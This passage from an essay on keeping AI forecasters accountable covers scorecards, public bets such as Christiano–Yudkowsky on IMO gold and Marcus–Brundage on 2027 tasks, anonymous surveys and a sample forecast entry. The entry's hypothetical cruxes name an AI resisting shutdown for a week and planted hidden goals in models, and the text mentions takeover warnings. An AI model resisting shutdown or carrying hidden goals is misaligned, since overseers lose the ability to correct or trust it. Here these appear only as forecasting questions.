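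A scorecard makes errors less embarrassing if the forecaster has said how many to expect. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum listed five things AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, gave each about an 80% chance, and expected to get four right, so one miss would be a sign of good calibration. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster would do the grading, but Brooks and the *AI 2027* team both grade themselves.

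### Bets

A bet sets the question and the stakes in advance, so the loser can't easily redefine the question later and owes only the agreed amount.

In February 2022 Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students in any year up to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked only credibility. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano (16/8). If none did, Christiano would get only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (92/84). Christiano later agreed that observers could reasonably adjust by much less, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

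He also said how losing would change his other views. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very sudden leap in AI's abilities) from 30% to 50%. By the averaging rule, four years without a gold should have lowered the first probability only to (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40)/0.92 = 24% and the second to 28%.

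In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. In an earlier comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained how he arrived at his estimate of 8%. His snap judgment was that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at actual problems, but thought "a desire for consistency" had helped keep it low. He considered this a minor factor, because AI had also made faster progress in mathematics than he expected. Still, his comment is a rare case of an AI researcher reporting in himself the effect that Falk and Zimmermann found in their students.

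Christiano's broader view has changed a great deal, but the lost bet probably explains little of the change. By late 2023, well before the medals, he already put a 40% chance on AI capable of building a Dyson sphere existing by 2040, which is a harder test than transformative AI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. However, the evidence he cited that month was newer than the medals.

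The medals may not have deserved much weight anyway. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano lost the bet, but he had separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at about 4%, and in 2025 both models failed on it. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of what the original disagreement was about.

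In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet, still open, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks they agreed on, which include versions of all those Marcus had listed for Elon Musk in 2022 except the cooking. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident that AI will manage eight. However, both men have pledged to donate their stakes even if they win, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

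They left the verdict to judges they would choose together, which avoids Brooks's problem of grading himself. The judges will have a hard time, because two of the tasks, writing Pulitzer-caliber books and writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, are matters of taste. For Brundage to win, AI can fail only two tasks, so it must do at least one of these or make Nobel-caliber discoveries.

On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of the bet's tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". This was one bettor's own count, made before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A day later, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called OpenAI's new model impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model built symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, as he had long said AI should. He may be right, but an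 essayist can count a powerful new model as a success for his own theory. The bet is useful because its outcome depends only on whether AI can do the tasks. Neither man has lost yet, so neither has had to say whether losing would change his larger view.

Newer bets come closer to the main dispute about AI's effects. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a $300,000 wager on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 on no. The bet is worth taking for MacAskill's side if they think the chance is above 20%. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a crash won't count. But like Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, this one doesn't test whether AI is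 dangerous.

People can also decline to bet. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on predictions of superhuman AI and that Musk never replied. Such silence is weak evidence, since a person may have other reasons not to bet.

### Anonymous answers and separate forecasters

If researchers hide changes of mind to protect their reputations, they should be more candid when they answer anonymously. In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, scientists anonymously reported far more doubts than they had made public. The evidence about AI risk is less clear, because anonymous surveys have produced both high and low estimates. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to give their p(doom) either anonymously or under their own names, and compare the answers.

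In a small field, colleagues may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous answer. A method called randomized response protects people better. Each researcher privately flips a coin before answering whether their p(doom) has fallen by half in the past two years. Those who get heads say yes regardless of the truth, and the rest answer honestly. If 60 of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other ten or so were among the roughly 50 who answered honestly, which suggests that about 20% of researchers changed their minds. A yes doesn't prove that the person who gave it did. The added randomness makes the estimate less precise, and with 100 people it could easily be ten percentage points off.

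Anonymity only makes people freer to say what they think. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people held to an answer they had written on a sheet nobody else would see, so researchers may also be reluctant to revise a p(doom) they have kept secret.

Organizations can instead separate the people who estimate the risk from those who campaign or raise money based on it. A forecaster who has never told donors that the danger is high can lower an estimate without contradicting a fundraising pitch. The study of California banks, where new executives wrote off bad loans that their predecessors had kept on the books, suggests that this could work, although the executives weren't randomly assigned. The AI Futures Project has only partly separated these roles. It attributes each forecast to a person, but the same people also campaign for a slowdown.

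A paid forecaster still knows which answer their employer would find convenient, and managers can delay an awkward report. A board could reduce both problems by hiring forecasters for a fixed term and setting the publication date before anyone knows the result.

### An entry a researcher could publish

Most of these practices fit into a short public entry. The numbers below are invented, and a skeptic could use the same form with a much lower starting estimate. Each crux satisfies the averaging rule: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12% for the first, and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12% for the second. The entry also covers a yes to both. If the two findings are independent evidence, multiplying the odds gives about 9%.

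| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before January 1, 2047, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. |
| Probability | 12%, as of January 1, 2027 |
| First crux | By the end of 2028, will an independent evaluator report that an AI system outside a test kept running for a week after its developer tried to shut it down? Chance of yes: 20%. |
| Change | Yes: up 8 points, to 20%. No: down 2 points, to 10%. |
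| Second crux | By the end of 2028, will developers in a blind test find the hidden goals that outsiders have planted in at least nine of ten advanced models? Chance of yes: 30%. |
| Change | Yes: down 7 points, to 5%. No: up 3 points, to 15%. |
| If both answers are yes | 9% |
| Who decides | Two named judges, one of them a critic of the researcher's view |
| Next revision | July 1, 2027, even if the number stays the same |
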